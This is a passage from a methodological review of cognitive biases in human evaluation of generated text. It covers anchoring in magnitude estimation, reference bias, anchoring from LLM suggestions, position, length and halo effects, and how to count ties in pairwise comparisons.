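In magnitude estimation, every judge sees the same reference text and the same number, which is an obvious possible source of shared error. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* whether anchoring bias, the pull of a judgment towards a number or example seen beforehand, could explain why judges agree in this format.

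They assigned 77 crowdworkers at random to four groups. Every worker used magnitude estimation to judge the readability and coherence of replies in 50 conversations. The replies came from the same three kinds of model as in the 2019 study, all much weaker than current chatbots. Some workers also saw a human reply and its score of 100, while the rest saw neither. Some judged readability and coherence on one screen, and others judged them on two successive screens. The last column shows the ICC for a single judge, calculated from each published ICC with the Spearman–Brown formula.

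| | Workers, without → with reference | Result, without → with reference | ICC for one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, mean rating | 18 → 22 | 58.92 → 72.94 | |
| One screen, ICC for readability | | 0.74 → 0.921 | 0.14 → 0.35 |
| One screen, ICC for coherence | | 0.76 → 0.855 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| Two screens, mean rating | 18 → 19 | 61.25 → 69.02 | |
| Two screens, ICC for readability | | 0.874 → 0.835 | 0.28 → 0.21 |
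| Two screens, ICC for coherence | | 0.151 → 0.727 | 0.01 → 0.12 |

Workers who saw the reference gave ratings closer to 100, and the shift was larger when both questions appeared on the same screen. Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other. Santhanam and colleagues conclude that anchoring bias may have caused the greater consistency.

A few workers account for much of this pattern. Santhanam and colleagues also split each group into workers who were faster and slower than the overall average of 57 minutes. Among the 50 faster workers, the reference hardly changed the mean, which was 71.19 without it and 73.53 with it on one screen, and 61.96 and 64.02 on two. Among the slower workers, the mean was 39.65 without the reference and 72.35 with it on one screen, and 58.75 and 83 on two. The groups of slower workers without a reference had only seven and four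 people. (One published table reverses the sizes of the faster and slower groups, but only the sizes given here reproduce the overall means.) Several people who happened to choose low numbers could have produced most of the effect.

The increase from 0.151 to 0.727 is just as fragile. In the group with the ICC of 0.151, the 11 workers who had never evaluated a conversation had an ICC of 0.46, while the seven who had done so had an ICC of −0.88, which means that their ratings did not agree at all. The increase might have been much smaller with seven different people in their place.

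Santhanam and colleagues call their study exploratory and say they can't tell whether the human reply or the number affected the workers, because they always showed the two together. They still recommend magnitude estimation for evaluating chatbots, citing earlier research, its higher consistency and the workers' preferences. Of the 77 workers, 42 preferred magnitude estimation and 35 preferred a Likert scale, a split that chance could easily produce. None of them used a Likert-type scale in the experiment, so the experiment can't show that magnitude estimation is better than one. It is also odd to recommend a format for its consistency after suggesting that a bias may have caused that consistency.

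### What a pull towards 100 does to agreement

A higher mean and a higher ICC look like two signs of the same bias, but a simple pull towards 100 does not raise the ICC. Let w be the strength of the pull, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every answer is 100). Then

score = (1 − w)q + 100w + u

ICC = (1 − w)²V(q) / ((1 − w)²V(q) + V(u))

Suppose the variance between texts, V(q), and the noise variance, V(u), are both 400, so the ICC is 0.5 without any pull. If w is 0.5, two texts that were 40 points apart are 20 points apart with the pull. V(q) falls to 100, V(u) stays at 400, and the ICC falls to 100/500 = 0.2. If the pull also halves the noise in each answer, V(u) falls to 100 and the ICC stays at 0.5. The ICC rises only if the reference reduces noise by a larger proportion than it reduces the differences between texts.

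In the 2020 results, mean readability rose from 64.97 to 83.13 on one screen, about half the distance to 100. If noise had stayed the same, pulling every score about halfway to 100 would have cut the ICC from 0.74 to about 0.45, even allowing for the four extra workers. Instead, the ICC rose to 0.921. The calculation is approximate because the researchers took logarithms before computing ICCs, but a uniform pull toward 100 clearly can't explain the result.

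A reference can raise agreement by getting judges to use the same scale. Without one, Ines might spread her answers from 10 to 500 while Tomas stays between 60 and 90. Let a be the factor by which a judge stretches the differences between texts, with an average of 1 across judges. Then

ICC = V(q) / (V(q) + V(a)V(q) + V(u))

If V(q) and V(u) are again 400 and V(a) is 0.5, the ICC is 400/1,000 = 0.4. If the reference leads all judges to use the same spread of scores, V(a) falls to 0 and the ICC rises to 0.5. This is legitimate calibration, because no judge's opinion of any text has changed. Researchers can often get the same benefit by standardising each judge's scores afterwards.

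A reference can also give all the judges the same information about an item. The human reply in the 2020 experiment was different for each conversation. Braggaar and colleagues mention that one conversation in the 2019 surveys included the line "first time watching f1!" Somebody who knows nothing about motor racing could learn from the human reply what a relevant answer looks like, and so judge coherence better. But the same person might instead reward replies for using the same words as the human one, which would also raise agreement.

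| What the reference does | Effect on ICC | Bias or calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls every answer towards 100 | Falls if noise stays fixed | Bias, though the order of the texts survives |
| Makes judges equally severe | Rises for absolute agreement only | Calibration |
| Makes judges use the same spread | Rises | Calibration |
| Helps judges understand what a good answer requires | Rises | Legitimate information |
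| Makes judges reward resemblance to the reference | Rises | Bias, unless resemblance is the goal |

Even the higher mean doesn't prove that workers were biased, because the reference changes what a score means. A 60 given without a reference is on a scale that the worker invented, while a 73 given with one means about three quarters as good as the human reply. Workers who followed the instructions could have produced both means without changing their opinion of any text.

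### Changing the number and keeping the text

To separate these explanations, a researcher could show three groups the same reference text and tell one group it is worth 50, another 100 and the third 200. Suppose Ines thinks a reply is half as good as the reference. If she treats the reference number as a unit of measurement, she answers 25, 50 or 100 depending on her group, and dividing by the reference number gives 0.5 each time. If she partly keeps to the numbers she usually gives, she might answer 40, 50 or 70, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35. An arbitrary number would then have changed the recorded quality of the reply. On a slider with fixed ends, the reference number is not a unit, so any shift towards it would be a bias.

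A fourth group could see the reference text without a number, and a fifth could see neither. Comparing these two groups would show how the text alone affects people's answers. The researcher would also need an independent measure of quality to tell whether the reference improved the answers or only changed them.

Psychologists have also run the reverse of this experiment, keeping the number fixed and changing the reference. Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, describe a study in which nine listeners judged loudness against five different reference tones, each assigned the number 10. For tones close to the reference, the listeners' answers were roughly in proportion to it. For much quieter tones, their answers moved towards the numbers people choose when they have no reference. In another experiment, a researcher told listeners only at the start that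 a tone had the value 10, then played it repeatedly. By the end, they gave that tone an average of 2.08.

Zwislocki and Goodman infer that people have a natural scale and return to it. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, counter that context affects the supposedly natural numbers too. Either way, researchers should not assume that judges of text use a reference number consistently as a unit.

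The 2019 study partly ran the experiment with varied numbers, because it assigned the human replies 100 for one group and calculated numbers for another. Each human reply should therefore have had two different numbers, and Santhanam and Shaikh could have checked whether answers changed with the number. They published only overall figures, and their ICCs can't settle the question, because a varying number raises agreement if all judges follow it equally but adds noise if only some do.

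The calculated numbers came from formulas for readability and similarity, so unlike random numbers, they might have carried some real information about each reply. Braggaar and colleagues also found that the conversations and replies differed slightly between surveys.

Braggaar and colleagues' repeat of the study gives little sign that the number mattered. The ICCs for readability and coherence were 0.91 and 0.90 with calculated numbers, almost the same as with a fixed 100. Santhanam and Shaikh had suspected anchoring because the two criteria were closely correlated, but in the repeat that correlation fell to 0.06 with the fixed number and 0.24 with the calculated ones. The analyses may not match exactly, however. Braggaar and colleagues believe the original researchers converted magnitudes to ranks, but could not reproduce that step. Ranking would also explain why the original ICCs for magnitude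 estimation stayed the same when differences in raters' severity counted against agreement.

### Changing the text and leaving out the number

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, isolated the effect of the reference text. Twenty people scored the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale for how much of a human reference translation's meaning each one expressed. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different set of references. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.373 between judges who shared a reference and 0.330 between those who did not.

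One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". Judges given the reference "But all this is beyond your control" rated it 3.4 on average, while those given "However, you cannot choose yourself" rated it 2.0. Fomicheva and Specia conclude that judges favor translations that make the same choices as the reference.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found mistakes in how Fomicheva and Specia calculated their confidence intervals. The corrected intervals for the two kinds of pair overlap, so the difference in kappa is weak evidence. Ma and colleagues also question the groups' average scores, which differed by up to 0.76 points (1.98 to 2.74). People who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97 points on average, so Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary differences between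 judges might explain the gap between groups.

That comparison overstates the case for the skeptical view, because an average over five people should vary much less than one person's scores. Judging by the spread within the groups, the highest and lowest of four such averages would typically differ by only about 0.3 points by chance. The reference probably did affect how harshly people scored. That effect is harmless if every system is scored against the same references, but a preference for wording similar to the reference could favor one system over another.

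### Checks that don't rely on agreement

Ma and colleagues tested for that preference directly. They had professional translators correct each machine translation, seeing only the source and the machine's version. Crowdworkers then scored the machine translation twice, once against an ordinary human translation and once against the corrected version. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the machine made an error, leaving judges no harmless differences in wording to penalise. If judges were biased towards the wording of the ordinary human translation, good machine translations with unusual wording would score low against it and high against the corrected version.

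Hardly any translations scored very differently against the two kinds of reference. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 translations from Chinese to English and at 0.854 for 70 from English to Spanish. BLEU, which rewards matching words, correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. The two clearest exceptions arose because one reference contained a mistake and another gave a different but valid reading of an ambiguous phrase. This is better evidence than a comparison of kappas, since the two accounts predict different scores for particular translations. It doesn't rule out a small bias or errors that judges make with both kinds of reference. Ma and colleagues note that scores can be almost perfectly repeatable and still "both be biased in the same way".

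Another check is to have a fresh judge choose between results produced with and without an anchor. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students marked the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second corrected the result, while two others each corrected the output of a different computer parser. Where the answers differed, a fifth student ranked them without knowing where they came from. The fifth students preferred the answers that had started with a person in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. Both parsers scored about 82% against the answers that had started with a person, but 88% or 89% against the corrected versions of their own output.

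Most judgments of text lack the detailed rulebook that this task has, but a researcher could still use the same design. They could collect rankings of replies with and without a reference, then ask new judges which ranking is better wherever the two differ. Belz and Kow's picture descriptions allowed an even stronger check, which was whether readers found the right picture.

### Suggestions from language models

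Recent research on anchoring in annotation mostly concerns people who see a language model's answer before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. All five applied only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when they had not seen its suggestions, and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

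Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen them as text, although the model had not improved between the two tests. The conclusions about the conversations also changed. Workers applied a rare label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them.

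The suggestions might have helped workers notice themes they would otherwise have missed. Workers did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding, and they reported understanding the task better. But the higher agreement doesn't show whether the labels improved, because people given the same suggestion agree more whether it is good or bad. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who cite such agreement as a sign of reliability need reason to believe the model is right more often than people are.

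Automated judges can share errors without seeing each other's answers. In the same study, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against unassisted people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also reports that language models agreed more with one another than with human labels. A panel of models may therefore look reliable mainly because its members make the same mistakes.

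Where a task has right answers, researchers can measure how much accuracy people lose by trusting suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes people checking tables of emissions data that an AI system had already filled in. Those with a less favorable view of AI were more accurate overall. They changed some correct entries, but they left fewer errors in place.

One remedy is to collect people's judgments before showing them anything that might influence those judgments. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' characteristics in several languages, revealed the model's labels only after annotators had recorded their own. Judges who score texts relative to a reference have to see it first, but a researcher could ask Ines to rate the texts from 1 to 5 before showing her the reference and asking for magnitudes. If seeing the reference changes her order of the texts, the researcher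 can ask new judges which order is better.

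## Other biases that each format invites

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, list twelve biases that can affect judgments, including anchoring. For each, they give a question for researchers to ask before collecting data, such as whether workers can see what other people thought of an item. They also read 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020 and marked every bias that the published design could not rule out. Salience bias, in which a striking but irrelevant feature sways the worker, was possible in 93% of the papers, anchoring in 81% and the halo effect in 78%. Only eight papers considered such biases. The review did not measure how often the workers in those studies were biased.

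### How people use a rating scale

End-aversion is a reluctance to use the lowest and highest points of a scale. On a five-point scale, a judge may save the 5 for an exceptional text or feel that a 1 is unkind. This favors steady systems over uneven ones. Suppose system X deserves the ratings 3, 3, 3, 4 and system Y deserves 2, 2, 5, 5. Y should win by 3.5 to 3.25, but if the judge never goes above 4, Y's average drops to 3 and X wins. Standardizing the judge's scores afterwards doesn't help, because the data don't show which 4s should have been 5s.

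The evidence for end-aversion, the reluctance to choose the ends of a scale, comes mainly from questionnaires. Questionnaire designers counter it by softening the end labels, for example by writing "almost never" instead of "never", or by adding an extra point at each end that they expect few people to use. For stories, "among the best I have read this year" is easier to choose than "perfect".

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and it too is best known from survey research. It affects only ratings of agreement with statements such as "This story held my attention". If Tomas rates his agreement one point too high on each of three such statements, every story gets three extra points out of 15. Reversing half of the statements removes this excess. With two favorable statements and two unfavorable ones ("I was bored before the end"), he adds two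 points and takes two away. However, reversed statements are easy to misread, so it is often safer to ask a direct question, such as "How well did the story hold your attention?", with answers from "not at all" to "completely".

People also differ in which part of the scale they use. In *CoPiT* (2026), a study of machine translation for Mongolian in its traditional script, some annotators seemed to keep to the lower or upper part of a five-point scale. That is an inference from uneven agreement on just 12 sentences. The large judge effect in Belz and Kow's picture experiment is firmer evidence. Researchers can deal with differences in severity by having every judge rate every system or by giving all judges some of the same texts.

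### Drift over a session

A judge's standard can also shift while she works. Ines, for example, might mark down an average story because she has just read three superb ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator scoring texts for subjectivity noticed that texts got lower scores when they came after several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. None of these tasks involves judging the quality of generated text.

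Draws and colleagues looked for a lasting effect of the first judgment by having 109 crowdworkers rate search results on a seven-point scale, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting one side of a debate. Each worker's first rating correlated at 0.31 with the average of the rest. But workers who habitually rate high or low would produce the same correlation even if the first rating had no influence on later ones. A better test would give half the judges an excellent story first and the other half a poor one, then compare how the two groups rate the same later stories.

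If each judge reads the texts in a different random order, no system always follows a strong rival, and drift in a judge's scoring adds noise without favoring any system. Researchers can measure this drift by repeating a few early texts near the end of a session, and shorter sessions reduce the part caused by fatigue. Zouhar and colleagues also let judges return to earlier screens and change their scores.

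### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one impression of a text influences a rater's scores on every criterion. Ines may enjoy a story's opening so much that she gives the story a 5 for originality, plot and grammar, even though it has several grammatical mistakes. Her three scores then mostly reflect how much she liked the opening.

Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because a system that writes good plots may also write good sentences. *RankME* found lower correlations when it separated its criteria, which suggests a halo effect, but hiding the facts from some judges may also have lowered them. A cleaner test would add spelling mistakes to half the copies of a story. If those copies also get lower ratings for plot, a halo effect is the likely cause.

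Direct tests from other fields are of limited help. Draws and colleagues found no halo effect in their ratings of search results, but they tested whether workers who felt they knew the topic well used a different range of ratings, not whether one criterion affected another. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that scoring against a list of criteria is prone to halo effects, and cite research on how language learners' essays are marked.

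The usual remedy is to ask about each quality separately, but it doesn't always work. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges were more lenient towards answers with factual errors than towards those that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality independently improved the results of automated judges, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

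Rating specific criteria first can also influence the overall score. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), almost all annotators filled in six specific categories in the order shown on the screen before giving an overall rating. They may have inferred from the six categories what "overall" was supposed to mean. A researcher can check this by asking half of the judges for the overall rating first.

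### Left and right

In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favor the text on one side of the screen, or the one she reads last. Recent measurements show little of this bias in human judges. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. With so many votes, a bias of even half a percentage point would have been visible, although opposite biases in different people could cancel out in the average.

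*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) likewise reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. The study's three automated judges all chose the second answer more often than the first, one of them in over 60% of cases, so findings about position bias in language models may not hold for people.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a less even result. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. The gap was widest for slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may leave a fresher impression, but also that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores favored the second answer by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. Because the annotators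 could see both answers when they gave these scores, the scores can't show which explanation is right.

Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this problem. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

Koo, Lee and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023). Seventy-five crowdworkers, in groups of three, chose the more coherent of two answers from language models of the time. Each group saw 15 pairs in both orders, for a total of 750 presentations and 2,250 choices. On average, workers picked the same position both times in 20% of pairs. Someone flipping a coin would pick the first position twice in 25% of pairs, so 20% is not a clear sign of bias.

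It doesn't rule out a bias either. Let f be the share of pairs in which a worker picks the first position both times, and l the share in which the worker picks the last position both times. In all other pairs, each position wins once, so

share of choices for the first position = 0.5 + (f − l)/2

Koo and colleagues published only the larger of the two figures. If f is 0.20, l could be anything from 0 to 0.20, and the first position could have received anywhere from 50% to 60% of the choices. Ordinary inconsistency makes f and l equal, so a reader with both figures could distinguish it from a real preference for one position.

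### False majorities and irrelevant details

Koo and colleagues also tested whether extra information would sway people. In the bandwagon experiment, workers read a made-up statistic such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better". Each pair appeared twice, with the statistic favoring a different answer each time. In the attention experiment, workers read an irrelevant sentence instead, such as one saying that one of the systems likes to eat apples and oranges. Each experiment again had 75 workers and 750 presentations.

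| Manipulation | Average share of biased responses | Coin-flip baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 20% | about 25% |
| False majority | 47% | 25% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 35% | 25% |

The 25% baseline implies that a response counted as biased only if the worker went along with the added sentence both times. Workers with real opinions about the answers should do that less often than workers choosing at random, so the effects are probably larger than the table suggests. A false claim about what the majority preferred apparently changed many workers' choices, and even an irrelevant sentence changed some.

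Bandwagon effects can enter any format, so judges should not see other people's votes or any other information about the systems. Withholding this information is simple, but it is harder to stop judges from recognising a system by its output. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, the researchers shuffled the translations, but annotators sometimes recognised a source anyway, for instance because it never adapted foreign names. Regular users of a chatbot may recognise its style just as easily.

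### Length, formatting and tone

A long answer can look thorough before anyone has read it, and headings and bold type can make it look organised. Displaying answers side by side makes these differences obvious, but a judge who likes long texts will presumably also score them higher in a rating task.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated these effects for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

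P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B) + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in length between the answers, divided by their combined length and then standardised, and g is the strength of its association with winning. Lists, headers and bold text have their own terms. The estimates of g were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. An advantage of one standard deviation in length therefore multiplied the odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

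Length mattered less in the French votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary. They measured differences in another way than LMSYS did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The estimates also depend heavily on which other variables the model includes, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. The estimate for bold text was 27.0% by itself, 19.0% alongside other kinds of formatting, and 11.0% when length and language were also included. Bold text also mattered much less when users voted after several turns of conversation (3.1%) than after one (15.8%), but users decide for themselves whether to continue, so a longer conversation may not be the cause.

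Raw win rates show larger gaps. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures don't control for which models wrote the answers, and models that write longer answers may simply be better. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. Tone seems to matter too. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up to the LMSYS analysis, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

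These results are all correlations, so they do not prove bias. A complete explanation is often longer than an incomplete one, and a reader may be right to prefer it. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for every feature, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more, but the new ranking was no closer to results on tests of ability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.64, against 0.72 for the raw ranking. The adjustment may have removed some differences in quality along with the bias.

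For *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality, and the better documents were usually longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that regenerating a document changes nothing else that affects the comparison. Even if both assumptions hold, some of the 66% may reflect useful detail.

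Koo and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, split almost evenly by length, 52% to 48%. They were comparing answers with a reference answer, which may have given them something other than length to judge by.

Length can also affect whether people notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a language model's response. When the response was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly if it was of medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. The study doesn't show which response people would have preferred, but it suggests that judges may miss errors in a long text even if they don't prefer longer texts.

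Formatting is the easiest of these to control, since a researcher can display both answers as plain text. To control for length, the researcher can ask all systems for the same number of words, or publish the ranking with and without a length adjustment, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. If layout and length are part of what users want from a chat answer, controlling for them makes the comparison fairer but less realistic.

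### The text next to it

A decent text can look weak beside a brilliant one. Zouhar and colleagues found that this contrast effect was small when raters saw several translations on one screen. The same system scored about half a point out of 100 lower, on average, when a stronger translation was present. Similar-looking neighbours made even less difference (about 0.2 points), as did a translation's position on the screen. A half-point shift can reorder only systems that are nearly tied, and choosing the neighbours at random spreads the effect fairly evenly across systems.

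When Zouhar and colleagues showed judges two translations at a time, scores given on the same screen differed by 14.7 points on average, and scores given on different screens by 18.9. They take the smaller difference as a sign of greater consistency, but judges may also hesitate to give neighbouring texts very different scores.

These measurements come from translation, where all the texts share a meaning, so contrast may be stronger between two unrelated stories. When judges simply pick the better text, contrast should do little harm as long as it only exaggerates an existing difference. It matters more when they rate the strength of their preference, because "much better" may reflect the weakness of the other text as much as the quality of the winner. A text shown alongside can also change which qualities the judge notices, which can reverse the order of two texts.

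### How researchers word the question

Every format depends on a question put to evaluators, and papers usually don't report its wording. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 with a human evaluation, only 8 gave the wording.

Wording can favor one system. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" implies that A is more fluent; a neutral wording is "How do A and B compare in fluency?" Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Schoch and colleagues imagine a system that ends every sentence with a full stop, and a researcher who tells judges that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. Workers who want to be paid then have a reason to rate that system as more formal. Sample texts that resemble one system's output can also become the standard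 for judging the others.

These examples are hypothetical. The experimental evidence that Schoch and colleagues cite comes from psychology and from research on computer interfaces, including a 2012 study in which people favored a design they believed the interviewer had made, even when it was worse. It is therefore uncertain how much wording changes judgments of generated text, but this is easy to test. A researcher can ask half of the judges which text is better and the other half which is worse, and see whether the two groups agree. Publishing the full instructions lets readers spot leading questions.

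### What swapping sides can cancel

Suppose systems X and Y write equally good stories, but X's are always longer. Judges choose the text on the left 4 percentage points more often than they should, and the longer text 6 points more often. The researcher runs 1,000 comparisons and puts each system's story on the left in half of them.

| | Comparisons | Share won by X | Wins for X |
|---|---|---|---|
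| X on the left | 500 | 50 + 6 + 4 = 60% | 300 |
| X on the right | 500 | 50 + 6 − 4 = 52% | 260 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56% | 560 |

X would have won 60% of comparisons if it had always been on the left. Balancing the order removes the 4 points due to position but leaves the 6 due to length. The remaining lead is statistically significant, so the researcher might well conclude that X writes better stories.

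Researchers can cancel out position bias by giving each system the favoured side equally often. They can also distribute reading order, neighbouring texts, and harsh or generous judges evenly among the systems. Length bias remains however the texts are arranged, because length is a property of the text itself.

A regression such as the one LMSYS used can estimate the effect of length only if the lengths vary enough. If some of Y's stories were longer than X's, the researcher could check whether X's lead disappears in those pairs. If these are the only two systems and X's stories are always twice as long, no calculation can separate the effect of length from raters' preference for X.

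Strong position bias also shrinks the preferred text's measured lead, even when the order is balanced. Suppose that half of all judgments go to the left-hand text regardless of content, while the other half favor X by 70 to 30. X then wins 60% overall, so its lead shrinks from 40 points to 20. Showing some pairs in both orders reveals how often judgments depend on position.

| Bias | Format most affected | Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
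|---|---|---|---|
| End-aversion | Ratings | Use milder end labels | Mainly questionnaires |
| Acquiescence | Agree–disagree ratings | Reverse half the statements, or ask directly | Mainly questionnaires |
| Personal scale use | Ratings | Have all judges rate all systems, or share some texts | Generated descriptions and translations |
| Drift | Ratings | Randomise the order and repeat some texts | Only other judgments, such as subjectivity and emotion |
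| Halo effect | Ratings on several criteria | Use separate tasks and vary the order of questions | Indirect for generated text; also essay marking |
| Position | Pairwise comparison | Balance the sides | Human votes on chat answers |
| False majority, irrelevant details | Any; tested in pairwise comparison | Hide votes and system names | An experiment with generated answers |
| Length, formatting, tone | Pairwise comparison, probably ratings too | Match or adjust, and publish both rankings | Mostly correlations in human votes |
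| Contrast | Any format with several texts on screen | Choose neighbours at random | Machine translation |
| Question wording | All | Use neutral wording and publish it | Only psychology and interface research |

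## What a tie means and how to count it

Position bias does the most harm when a judge has no preference. A judge who finds two stories equally good but can only answer "left" or "right" may choose based on position. A tie option lets the judge answer honestly, but the researcher then has to decide how to count ties.

### Forced choice or a tie option

The argument for forcing a choice is that people often have weak preferences they would not bother to report. Suppose Ines would call 30 pairs ties, but when forced to choose, she picks the better story in 18 of them. She would expect to get only 15 right by guessing, and a tie option would lose this information. A forced choice also stops a hurried worker from glancing at each pair and clicking "tie". Researchers who allow ties can make recording one take some effort, as Belz and Kow did with their tick box.

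Some evidence from an automated judge suggests that weak preferences are informative. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared two ways of predicting how visitors to Chatbot Arena voted. One used GPT-4.1 to judge which answer was better, and the other checked each answer for key facts, or "nuggets". GPT-4.1 declared ties in only 4.25% of conversations, so it was close to making a forced choice. It picked the same winner as the human voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, compared with 1,862 and 817 for the nugget method. That is 436 more correct choices and 285 more wrong ones, so about 60% of the extra choices were right. People's weak preferences may be more or less reliable than that.

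Forced choice has the drawback of recording a guess in the same way as a firm preference. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a public dataset for training language models. Two answers both explain that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, yet the dataset labels one the winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained models on pairs of translations and summaries, and found that adding nearly equal pairs, each with a nominal winner, made the models worse. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used a training method that allows for ties, the models did not get worse.

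A researcher can also collect both ties and forced choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, describe a procedure in which judges first choose among "left", "right" and "tie", and those who choose "tie" then say which text they would pick if they had to. Declaring a tie therefore saves judges no effort, and the researcher can analyse the data with or without the forced choices. If those choices reverse whenever the texts swap sides, they are probably guesses.

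### Five meanings of a tie

| What the judge means | Example | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| No visible difference | Two stories differ by one adjective | The outputs are nearly the same |
| Both good | Ines would publish either story | Both systems are good enough for this prompt |
| Both bad | Both stories break off in mid-sentence | Neither system is good enough |
| Strengths that offset | One story is funnier, the other better plotted | The winner depends on what the reader values |
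| Prompt too easy | Both chatbots name the capital of France | Only a harder prompt could separate the systems |

The meanings of a tie can overlap, since an easy prompt often produces two good answers. Offsetting strengths are different from indifference, because a reader who cares mostly about humor would have a clear favorite. Ten judges who all declare a tie probably see little difference in overall quality between two stories, while ten who split five to five disagree, perhaps strongly. Counting a tie as half a vote gives each story 50% in both cases.

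Some evaluations have more than one kind of tie. BigCodeArena, a website where people run and compare programs written by AI, has separate buttons for "Tie" and "Both Bad". *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used four labels: first better, second better, equally good and equally bad. An automated judge applied them to pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems, but people could use the same labels for stories. Separating good ties from bad ones recovers some of the information about absolute quality that pairwise comparison normally lacks. The labels still do not show whether two texts tied because their different strengths balanced out, so a researcher who wants to know that has to ask judges for their reasons.

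A tie from an automated judge can reflect position bias rather than a verdict that the answers are equal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

### Forty wins, thirty losses and thirty ties

Suppose judges compare systems X and Y on 100 prompts. They prefer X on 40, prefer Y on 30, and declare a tie on the other 30.

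| Treatment of ties | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 / 70 | 57% |
| Give half a vote to each system | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Count them against X, the first system | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count them as wins for X | (40 + 30) / 100 | 70% |

Dropping ties shows which system judges prefer when they have a preference, but it hides how often they have one. With 4 wins, 3 losses and 93 ties, system X would still score 57%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50.5%, which better reflects how close the systems are.

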